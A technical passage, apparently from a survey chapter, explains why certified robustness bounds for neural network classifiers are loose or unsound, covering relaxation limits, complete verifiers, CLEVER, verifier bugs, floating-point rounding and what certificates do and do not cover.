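Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, list several reasons why certified bounds are loose. A relaxation encloses each neuron separately, so it can allow combinations of values within a layer that never occur together. Each unstable ReLU adds its own error. Loose bounds in early layers also widen the intervals in later ones, so the error tends to grow with depth.

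Two neurons are enough to see the effect. At (0, 0) the network of the running example predicts its other class, and the margin of that class is

0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the two ReLU terms add up to at most 2ε. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.25, so the true radius is 0.25.

Both terms have a negative sign, so a linear verifier replaces them with their upper lines. Each neuron receives values from −2ε to 2ε, which gives a slope of 0.5 and the lines 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + ε and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + ε. Their sum is x₁ + 2ε, which is at most 3ε. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.5 − 3ε, so the certified radius is 1/6, or about 0.167. The bound is lowest at points such as (ε, 0), where each line equals 1.5ε but each ReLU outputs only ε.

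Better slopes can't raise the certified radius here. CROWN and α-CROWN choose the slopes of the lower lines, which don't affect the bound in this case, and the upper line is already the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU over the whole interval. Fast-Lin, CROWN and α-CROWN therefore all certify a radius of 0.167.

Salman and colleagues showed that this limit is general. They described Fast-Lin, CROWN and many other verifiers as special cases of one framework, in which each ReLU gets its own convex enclosure. The tightest such enclosure is the triangle between the upper line and the ReLU's graph. They also proved that verifiers using the dual problem, an equivalent way to bound a minimum from below, cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle does. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

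### Splitting the problem into cases

Complete verifiers get past the barrier by considering cases. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so it needs no approximation once we assume the sign of its input. The cases together cover the whole ball, so the ball is safe if every case passes. Branch and bound first tries a fast relaxation on each case and splits only the cases that fail.

The smallest margin in the ball of radius 0.2 around (0, 0) is 0.1. The relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.1, so it does not certify the ball at first. We write z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

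1. Assume that z₁ is at most 0. The first ReLU outputs 0. The upper line of the second is 0.5z₂ + 0.2, which is at most 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.1 and this case passes.
2. Assume that z₁ is at least 0. The first ReLU outputs z₁ exactly, but the second is still unstable. At (0.2, 0.2) the first term is 0.4 and the upper line of the second is 0.2, so the bound is again −0.1. The verifier has to split this case.
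3. Assume in addition that z₂ is at most 0. The terms add up to x₁ + x₂, which is at most 0.4. The margin is at least 0.1, and this case passes.
4. Assume instead that z₂ is at least 0. The terms add up to 2x₁, which is also at most 0.4, and this case passes too.

The verifier has now certified a ball that no relaxation of single neurons could certify.

The number of cases can double with every unstable neuron, so 100 unstable neurons give up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Branch and bound is practical only when the relaxation settles most cases before the verifier has to split them further.

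Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) leaves the splitting to general optimization software. Each unstable ReLU, with input z between l and u and output h, gets an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1. Four inequalities connect them:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 1 forces h = z, and setting a to 0 forces h = 0, so the inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe the triangle again. Requiring a to be a whole number makes the method exact but slow.

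Early complete verifiers could handle only tiny networks. Weng and colleagues report that Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, could take a few hours on a single input for a network with 300 hidden neurons.

In practice, people run complete verifiers with a time limit, and if the verifier doesn't finish checking a ball in time, that ball stays undecided. The verifier then gives an interval that contains the true radius instead of an exact value.

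A verifier can leave a large share of a test set undecided. Salman and colleagues ran a MILP verifier with a one-hour limit on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of their MNIST networks had only two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and ordinary training. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, they established that this network errs under attack on 53.37% of the test images and is safe on 5.96%. The remaining 40.67% were undecided, so the true error under attack is between 53.37% and 94.04%.

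### Gaps measured in 2018 and 2019

The table lists mean ℓ∞ radii for targeted attacks from two 2018 papers. Weng and colleagues averaged over 100 images, and Boopathy and colleagues averaged over 10 for the network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | Paper | Certified | Exact | Attack bound | Attack bound ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
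| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | Weng and colleagues | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 neurons | Weng and colleagues | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | Weng and colleagues | 0.0082 | unknown | 0.1303 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 neurons | Weng and colleagues | 0.0009 | unknown | 0.0187 | 21 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7-layer convolutional | Boopathy and colleagues | 0.0003 | unknown | 0.4773 | about 1,600 |

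The exact radii come from Reluplex, which could handle only the two smallest networks. On the first, the mean true radius was 2.5 times the mean certified radius, while the attack's upper bound was only 4% above the true radius. Nearly all of the gap between the two bounds therefore came from the looseness of the verifier's bound. On the second, the true radius was 3 times the certified one, and the attack's bound was 19% above the true radius.

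For the larger networks, nobody can divide the gap between verifier and attack in this way. The last row does not prove that the certified radius was 1,600 times too small, because the attack bound of 0.4773 suggests that the attack was very weak. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 0.5 can turn any image uniform gray, so 0.4773 is almost enough to erase the picture. The certified radius was hardly more informative, since it was less than a tenth of 1/255, the smallest step between two pixel values in an ordinary image file. It took about an hour and a half to compute for each image.

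Salman and colleagues then tested whether a better relaxation would close the gap. They computed the best bound that their framework allows by solving linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron. This and their other experiments took more than 22 years of processor time in total. Because the computation was so slow, they measured radii on only ten images per dataset, and they report the median gaps.

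The slower bound was only slightly better than a fast one. On MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the attack bounds were still 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii. On MNIST networks trained to be easy to verify, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 for every network. Part of the gap may again come from the attack, so these ratios are upper limits on the looseness of the relaxation.

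### Training networks for the verifier

Certified training computes the loss from the verifier's lower bounds on the margins over the whole ball, instead of from the margins at the original image. Training can improve these bounds by making the network more robust, but also by reducing how much the relaxation loses on it, which is why certified training gives tighter radii. It also helps complete verifiers. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, the MILP verifier finished within the time limit on the networks with certified training but reached the limit on the others.

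Surprisingly, the loosest relaxation, interval arithmetic, works best for training networks to be certified. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes this to its relative smoothness and continuity, which make the loss easier to optimize. However, training only on interval bounds substantially lowers a network's ordinary accuracy, so recent methods combine interval bounds with actual attacks. In CC-IBP, each margin in the loss is a weighted average of the margin under an attack and its lower bound from interval arithmetic. De Palma adds an adversarially trained teacher network and trains the new network to bring its internal features closer to the teacher's.

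De Palma compared teachers and students with a current branch-and-bound verifier, which had up to ten minutes per image. For CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the student classified 70.71% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The verifier certified 64.4% of the images it checked, so the two figures differ by only about 6 points. The teacher classified 73.26% correctly under attack, but the verifier certified just 1.2%. Both certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, because branch and bound takes so long on the teachers. The student was easier to verify but less accurate on unperturbed images, at 81.55% against the teacher's 88.23%.

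*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the same contrast with α,β-CROWN, using students that imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. On MNIST at radius 0.1, one student withstood AutoAttack on 98.55% of the images, and α,β-CROWN certified 98.53%. The teacher withstood the attacks on 98.97%, but α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. It also certified none of the first ten for the other four teachers, which covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

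Ten images are a small sample, and verification does not always fail. De Palma certified 17.4% of 500 images for a TinyImageNet teacher network at radius 1/255. Still, the verifiers of 2026 give bounds close to the true values mainly on networks trained for verification. They can usually certify little on a network that has only had adversarial training, even if it has just 7 layers.

### Comparing two networks

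A certified radius can be low because the network is fragile or because the verifier is loose, and the radius alone isn't enough to tell which. Suppose network A has a true radius of 0.10 and a certified radius of 0.02, while network B has a true radius of 0.05 and a certified radius of 0.04. Someone who sees only the certified radii would choose B, although A withstands perturbations twice as large.

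A comparison between two networks can be unfair even when the same verifier checks both, because the verifier doesn't lose the same fraction of the radius on each. In the previous section, for example, rescaling a network's weights left its function unchanged but cut the radius certified by the product of norms from 0.375 to 0.068.

Salman and colleagues' results show how large the distortion can be on trained networks. They checked two MNIST networks with the same two-hidden-layer design at radius 0.1, one with adversarial training and the other with certified training. A fast linear verifier could guarantee only that error under attack was at most 71.34% for the first network and 18.32% for the second, a difference of 53 points between the bounds. The MILP verifier placed the first network's error between 16.25% and 34.37%, and the second's at exactly 14.45%. The network with certified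 training was therefore more robust by about 2 to 20 points. The fast verifier ranked the two networks correctly but exaggerated the difference at least 2.6 times.

In De Palma's CIFAR-10 comparison, it is uncertain even whether the student or the teacher is more robust. The certified share of images is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, and the share that survived attack is an upper limit. These limits put the student between roughly 64% and 71%, and the teacher between 1% and 73%. The certified shares alone would make the student look more than fifty times as robust. The teacher's share surviving attack is about 3 points higher, but this doesn't show that the teacher is more robust, because a stronger attack might succeed on more of its images.

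If one network's certified radius exceeds another's attack bound, the first network has the larger true radius, however loose the verifier is. In Weng and colleagues' data, adversarial training raised Fast-Lin's mean certified radius from 0.022 to 0.173 for an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. The mean attack bound without adversarial training was 0.148, so the mean true radius also increased, provided that the averages cover comparable images. With four layers, the certified mean rose by an even larger factor, from 0.008 to 0.112, but remained below the attack bound of 0.130 for the network without adversarial training, so the bounds alone don't prove that the true radius grew.

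### CLEVER: an estimate without a guarantee

Since certified radii were so small on large networks, Weng and colleagues also proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound instead of proving one. Like Fast-Lip, it divides the margin m(x) by a Lipschitz constant L that holds within a ball around the input. For a differentiable margin, L is the largest gradient norm in the ball, measured in the dual norm. Fast-Lip proves an upper limit on L, whereas CLEVER estimates L from a random sample:

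1. Choose 1,024 random points in the ball, compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests this family because it has a finite upper end point.
4. Use the estimated end point as L. The score is m(x)/L, or the radius of the sampling ball if that is smaller.

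The calculation needs only gradients, so it works on networks far too large for the verifiers of the time. On the smallest MNIST network in the table above, the mean score was 0.0428, closer to the true mean of 0.0777 than Fast-Lin's 0.0309.

But the score is not guaranteed to be below the true radius. The steepest part of the ball may be so small that no sample falls into it, which makes the estimated L too low and the score too high. Weng and colleagues checked for this on networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, by comparing scores with attack bounds image by image. For an Inception-v3 network and ℓ2 perturbations, the score exceeded the attack bound on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on how they chose the target class. The score is provably too high in these cases, because the true radius cannot exceed the attack bound. Weng and colleagues note that the differences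 were fairly small. On two other networks, the score exceeded the attack bound on at most 4% of the images.

Boopathy and colleagues' results show a larger error. For a small residual network on MNIST, the mean ℓ2 CLEVER score was 0.7046, while the mean attack bound on the same ten images and targets was only 0.2892. At least one image's score must therefore have exceeded its attack bound, and since an attack bound is an upper bound on the true radius, CLEVER overestimated the radius for that image. The mean certified radius for this network was 0.0739, about a quarter of the mean attack bound, but each certified radius is a valid lower bound.

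Goodfellow (2018) states the basic objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He showed that inserting a staircase function into a fragile network can make the score fail completely. The function rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit, which hardly changes the images, so the network remains about as fragile as before. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER scores the network as extremely robust, as if its output were constant.

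CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite L, and a staircase with jumps has none. Goodfellow met this objection by replacing the jumps with very steep ramps. L is then finite, and if the ramps are narrow enough, the sample will almost certainly miss them. He added that rounding can accidentally have a similar effect, for example when a sigmoid unit is so close to its limit that the computer stores its gradient as zero. CLEVER's output does not indicate when this happens.

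Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the CLEVER score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. These designers can leave the rounding step out of the gradient computation and use the gradient of the rest of the network at the rounded input. When they tested this method on 100 ImageNet images with a 121-layer network, neither rounding the colors to 3 bits nor JPEG compression made the network look more robust. The mean score for random targets fell from 0.356 to 0.262 with rounding and to 0.278 with JPEG compression.

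This correction works when the designer knows which layer hides the gradients. Goodfellow had already accepted that users might get reasonable estimates if they recognize the problem and remove its cause, but someone who sees only a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. The correction also doesn't solve the sampling problem, because a finite sample can miss the steepest point even when the gradients are accurate.

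## What a certificate assumes and what it covers

A certified radius is the conclusion of an argument. Suppose a verifier certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02 for a photograph that a network classifies as a stop sign. To infer that small changes to the photograph won't alter what the deployed network does, one has to accept four premises:

1. The verifier's method is sound.
2. The verifier's code carries out this method correctly.
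3. The deployed network computes the function that the verifier analyzed.
4. The perturbation ball contains the changes that matter in use.

A loose bound makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but the certificate is still true. If one of the first three premises fails, the certified radius may exceed the true one. If only the fourth fails, the certificate is true but may be largely irrelevant to the input changes that occur in use.

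### The mathematics of the bound

The proofs behind interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin and CROWN are short and rarely doubted, but a small change to a sound method can make its certificates invalid. A Lipschitz certificate in ℓ2 needs the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of each weight matrix, which programs approximate iteratively. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that of two common procedures, power iteration approaches the norm from below and Gram iteration approaches it from above. Only Gram iteration therefore gives a valid upper bound on how fast the margin can fall.

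In the running example at (1, 0), the certified ℓ2 radius of 1.5/2 = 0.75 is also the true radius. If a program stopped too early and used a Lipschitz constant of 1.9 instead of 2, it would certify a radius of 0.79, and the certificate would be false.

Proofs on paper can also contain mistakes, so Murray wrote the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each logical step by computer, and added only standard properties of spectral norms as axioms.

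### Errors in the verifier's code

Verifiers are large programs, and a bug can make one certify an unsafe ball as safe. Such an error is hard to notice because running the network on a single input can confirm a claimed adversarial example but not a claim of safety.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of vision transformer problems from the 2023 verification competition. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, and a verifier called Marabou reported that it had proved them all. The organizers later found that these proofs were unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

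Zhou and colleagues then built a set of test problems with known answers. They generated random inputs with 10 to 75 values, chose a hidden counterexample near the edge of each input's perturbation ball, and trained small networks to misclassify that counterexample but withstand attacks everywhere else in the ball. They kept a problem only if strong attacks, including AutoAttack and a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, failed to find a counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also added problems without a planted counterexample so that developers could not assume every ball was unsafe.

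The counterexamples are hard to find because they occupy tiny pockets. For one network with a perturbation radius of 0.5, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was about 0.00026. An attack that follows the slope of the margin is unlikely to hit such a pocket, but a sound verifier has to account for it.

Three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested made false claims:

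- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each declared 10 of the 206 unsafe balls safe in their usual mode, which splits problems by the signs of the neurons. When they split the input region instead, they made 7 and 4 false claims, respectively.
- The 2023 version of Marabou declared 29 unsafe balls safe, 19 of them on vision transformers. The 2024 version made no false claims, but it no longer supported transformers.
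- The fourth verifier, PyRAT, made none.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause, a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both used to compute their bounds. Some networks contain average pooling layers, which slide a small window across the image and average the values inside it. The library's code was written only for windows that move by their own width, so that consecutive windows never overlap. When a window moved by a different distance, the library computed wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from the connection to an external optimization program, but the exact cause remained unknown.

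This bug also shows why agreement between verifiers is weak evidence when they share code. On these networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would often have issued the same false certificate, even though they look like independent tools.

A verifier can pass such a test and still be unsound, because the test reveals only the errors that its networks trigger. No verifier produced a false claim on the 16 networks built only from fully connected layers or from ReLU convolutions without pooling, although two of the verifiers contained the pooling bug.

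### Error counts in the 2026 competition

In the annual competition, a wrong answer loses 150 points, as many as 15 correct answers earn. The organizers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues count a tool's claim to have found a counterexample as correct only if the counterexample is valid. A tool that falsely claims safety therefore loses points only if another participant finds a valid counterexample.

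Deciding whether a counterexample is valid is a numerical problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the running example at (1, 0), the ball of radius 0.7499 is safe, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.75. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, a verifier that proves the ball safe and an attack that finds the point at 0.75 would both count as correct.

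In 2026 the organizers required the input to lie exactly inside the original region. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program and checked the output against the original condition. If the output satisfied the condition only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organizers could not use the counterexample to penalize another tool for reporting safety. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise. The standard program also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

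The table gives the results for a selection of tools in the regular track.

| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both claims of safety that another tool refuted and claims of a violation that came without a valid counterexample. Only the first kind of error produces a false certificate, so the column can't be read as the number of false proofs. Agate, which its developer calls an early implementation, submitted no accepted counterexamples, so many of its 955 errors may be of the second kind.

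Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 were on safeNLP, a set of problems about classifying sentences, and 8 were on the competition's version of SoundnessBench. Other tools found valid counterexamples to all 8 SoundnessBench problems, but the published counts do not show whether NeuralSAT had declared them safe or submitted invalid counterexamples. On safeNLP, it answered 89% of the problems correctly but scored zero because of the penalties.

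α,β-CROWN's only error was on a SoundnessBench problem that no other tool answered. Since nobody produced a counterexample that could have refuted a claim of safety, the organizers probably rejected a counterexample from α,β-CROWN itself. That one penalty cost it first place on this set of problems, where it solved 59 of 60 and Vibecheck solved 53.

The 2025 competition already included a version of SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in it had a counterexample, so any claim of safety probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version mixed safe and unsafe problems. The answers to another set of problems, SAT ReLU, are known because its designer generated 50 logical formulas that can be made true and 50 that cannot, then translated each into a small network whose output meets a stated condition for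 some input only if the formula can be made true. The tool SuperSimple made 14 errors on this set and none on any other set in the regular track.

### Proofs that another program can check

Testing can expose a faulty verifier, but it can't establish that a particular certificate is right. To establish that, a verifier can write down its proof, and a second, much simpler program can check it without repeating the search.

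The running example shows what such a proof could contain. For the ball of radius 0.7 around (1, 0), a verifier might record three inequalities:

- ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≥ x₁ + x₂
- ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≥ x₁ − x₂
- x₁ ≥ 0.3

The checker confirms that the first two inequalities hold for every ReLU and that the third holds throughout the ball. Adding the first two gives a margin of at least 2x₁ − 0.5, and the third makes this at least 0.1. The proof is valid as long as each step is, however the verifier chose the inequalities and even if its code has bugs. For a proof by cases, the checker also has to confirm that the cases cover the whole ball.

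Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods of producing proofs are tied to particular verifiers, so they cannot be used to test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring competition participants to submit a proof with each claim of safety, as they already must submit a counterexample with each claim of a violation.

The other remedy is to prove that the verifier's code is correct. This is most practical for Lipschitz certificates, because the program only has to compute a few norms and compare the margin with Lε. Murray describes a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has such a proof. It computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. A computer has checked the theorems behind Murray's own certifier, but the program that runs in the experiments is a separate Python implementation without a correctness proof.

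Neither remedy shows that the deployed network computes the function the verifier analyzed, so even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different function.

### Rounding in the deployed network

The proofs in the previous sections treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each value with a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits.

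Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.2, then the exact sum of 101.2, which it rounds to 101. If it starts with 100, the first addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100, and the same happens twice more, so the result is 100.

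A careful verifier allows for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, a verifier that starts with the small numbers gets the interval from 101 to 102. That interval contains the exact sum but not 100, which a deployed network may compute if it adds the numbers in the other order.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact output correctly, and practically sound if it bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic and more elaborate methods such as CROWN can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Running the verifier with higher precision does not help, because it does not change how the deployed network rounds.

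Earlier work had exploited rounding. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs to a pretrained network that refute a complete verifier's robustness claims. Szász and colleagues recount that Zombori and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), instead designed a network that triggers numerical errors in the verifier's optimization software, so that the verifier misses behavior hidden in the network. Verifiers that only propagate bounds were not vulnerable to this attack.

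Szász and colleagues instead exploited the difference between the exact network and the deployed one. They modified a robustly trained MNIST network so that its predictions changed completely in certain computing environments. Some versions reacted to the number format, others to the order of additions. A modified network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in a normal environment, but only 0.11% in one that activated the hidden behavior. For one network, with the same library and graphics processor, accuracy depended only on whether the computer processed images singly or in batches of ten.

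Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of them. Every verifier missed the hidden behavior that depended on the number format and the hardest version of the one that depended on the order of additions. Every verifier passed an easier version of the latter, and some passed an intermediate version, which the researchers attribute partly to luck.

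Szász and colleagues ran the hardest network in eight environments, and it never misbehaved in any of them. They argue that a verifier should detect the problem anyway, since it is difficult to list every order of operations a complex system might use. A more important limitation is that the attack requires someone to tamper with the network. It shows that a certificate for a network from an untrusted source can be worthless, but it doesn't show how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks.

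### How often rounding causes false certificates

Murray's experiments examined ordinary networks directly, using the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. Any false certificate therefore had to come from rounding in the network, not from a bug or rounding in the certifier. The radius that a Lipschitz certificate gives is usually well below the true radius, and this gap might absorb the rounding errors.

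It did not absorb them completely. For each of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a search found 30 false certificates and then stopped. The inputs still looked like ordinary images, but they lay extremely close to a decision boundary, with ℓ2 radii of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. In a 16-bit format, which keeps fewer digits, the radii were about 0.0004 to 0.009.

Murray also searched for false certificates under more realistic conditions, using the standard radii for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141) and requiring both the original and the altered image to be ordinary 8-bit images. The search found none for any test image. To invalidate a certificate, rounding errors must exceed both the amount by which the image passed the test and the amount by which the Lipschitz bound overestimates the fall in the margin. In ordinary 32-bit networks, rounding errors are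 far too small for this on most images. A tighter verifier overestimates the fall by less, which reduces this accidental protection against rounding errors.

The protection disappears if someone manipulates the weights. Murray altered the MNIST network so that the changes almost cancel out in exact arithmetic but make the rounding errors about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those certified images, the search found an image within that radius that the network classifies differently. The counts were 204 for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of its certified images). All three counts are minimums, since the search may have missed others.

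### Certificates that account for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem, because the rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant. Rounding may slightly raise the output for one input and slightly lower it for another that is arbitrarily close, making their outputs differ by a fixed amount.

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the exact network and bounds the effect of rounding separately. In simplified form, let D be a limit on how far the computed margin can differ from the exact margin at any point in the ball. The exact margin at the original input is at least the computed margin minus D. Moving a distance ε lowers it by at most Lε, and computing the margin at the new point may lower the result by another D. The prediction is therefore safe if

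computed margin > Lε + 2D.

In the running example, with a margin of 1.5, an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 2 and D = 0.01, the certified radius is (1.5 − 0.02)/2 = 0.74 instead of 0.75. D is difficult to find because it has to hold for every input in the ball, not just the original image. The method also has to rule out overflow, which occurs when a number becomes too large for the format.

Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it still took only milliseconds per image. Accounting for rounding reduced certified accuracy only slightly on every model except the CIFAR-10 one, where measurements from a high-precision run of the network recovered most of the loss. Murray also tested GPUPoly, part of the ERAN verifier, which accounts for floating-point rounding too. In 32-bit arithmetic, its allowance for rounding was so large that it certified almost nothing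 on four of five image networks. Murray's theory covers only feed-forward networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh.

Another approach is to analyze the network as software, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general-purpose software verifiers on 912 neural network verification problems. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. In the same configuration, CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 incorrect ones, all false alarms. PeSCo wrongly declared 10 programs safe. A verifier's code therefore still needs to be checked, even if the verifier models the arithmetic precisely.

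Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the environment in which the network runs. If the computer always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can use the same order and rounding rules, and its intervals will contain the network's actual output. If the order varies from run to run, the verifier has to cover every possible order, which may take too much computation to be practical. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a possible alternative.

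### Stable does not mean correct

Even if the method, code and arithmetic are all correct, a certificate proves only that the prediction is the same throughout the ball, not that it is right. Brau and colleagues explain that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong in the surrounding ball. To certify correctness, a verifier would need the true label, which nobody has when the network is in use.

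A classifier that labels every image "cat" never changes its prediction, so a verifier can certify an infinite radius for every input. But on a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier is wrong 90% of the time. Researchers therefore usually count an image as a success only if the network also classifies it correctly.

Brau and colleagues add that whether a network is robust and whether that can be proved are independent. A network may be very hard to fool even if no verifier can certify it. A linear classifier's radius has an exact formula, but its margins may be tiny.

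A certificate also can't show that an input is genuine. The running example predicts one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and at both points the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the prediction has size 0.75. If an attacker replaces the first input with the second before it reaches the network, a complete verifier would give the altered input the same certified radius as the original, but with the attacker's preferred prediction. This doesn't violate the certificate for (1, 0), because the attacker moved the input by 2, which is outside the certified ball.

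An attacker who isn't bound by the norm can do the same with images by looking for a large change that people overlook and that moves the image deep into the wrong class, where the certified radius is large. A large certified radius is therefore not evidence that the image is free of tampering.

### When the ball is too large

A certified radius can be too large. If the ball around an input contains inputs with a different true label, a network that is robust over the whole ball misclassifies some inputs in it, because its prediction doesn't change.

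Suppose the top bar of a handwritten 7 covers nine white pixels. Erasing the bar leaves a digit that most people would read as a 1. This changes nine pixel values from 1 to 0, so the ℓ2 size of the change is 3, the square root of 9. If a verifier certifies an ℓ2 radius above 3 for the original image, it has also proved that the network classifies the altered image as a 7.

The distance between images with different labels limits how large a useful radius can be. Suppose a network correctly classifies two images that have different true labels and are a distance d apart. The balls of constant prediction around them cannot overlap, since a point in both would need two predictions, so the two true radii add up to at most d. The pairing argument of Bhagoji and colleagues uses the same geometry.

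For ℓ∞, image contrast shows the limit. At a radius of 0.4, an attacker can darken a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. The attacker can also fade an existing stroke to 0.6 while drawing a new one at 0.4.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They changed images little enough that certified networks provably kept their predictions, but enough that human labelers read a different digit. They call these images invariance-based adversarial examples because the network fails to react to a meaningful change, whereas ordinary adversarial examples make it react to a meaningless one.

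### Changes outside the ball

Many harmless-looking changes are far too large for the usual perturbation balls. If slightly brighter light raises every pixel value by 0.1, a person would still recognize the picture at once, but the ℓ∞ size of the change is 0.1, more than three times the customary limit of 8/255.

Movement has an even larger effect. Suppose a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, shifts sideways by one pixel on a black background. The shift turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1, the largest possible value, and its ℓ2 size is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The MNIST radius in Murray's experiments was 0.3. Rotating an object by a few degrees also changes many pixels near its edges by large amounts. A certificate for a small ball gives no guarantee against any of these changes, although the network may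 tolerate them.

Verifiers can certify other sets of inputs, provided that someone can describe the set mathematically. Ladner and colleagues list several examples from the 2026 competition:

- **Camera movement.** The MetaRoom problems ask whether a classifier of indoor objects keeps its prediction when the camera moves or turns. For each pixel, the designers computed the lowest and highest value during the movement and let the verifier treat all combinations of these values as possible. This includes every real view, along with many images that no camera position would produce. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimeter or 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases safe and found counterexamples in 6.
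- **Shear.** In another set, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks a ball around the numbers that control the slant. The best tools proved 64 of these 72 cases and refuted 8. The guarantee covers the images that the generator can produce, so its practical value depends on how well the generator imitates real distortions.
- **Rewording.** For safeNLP, the designers reworded sentences without changing their meaning, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier checks whether a small network gives every point in the box the same class. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. A rewording that the designers did not generate may lie outside the box, while a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

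In all three cases, the verifier proves a theorem about a set of numbers. It cannot check whether that set represents camera movements, slanted digits or paraphrases.

### Norm and pixel scale

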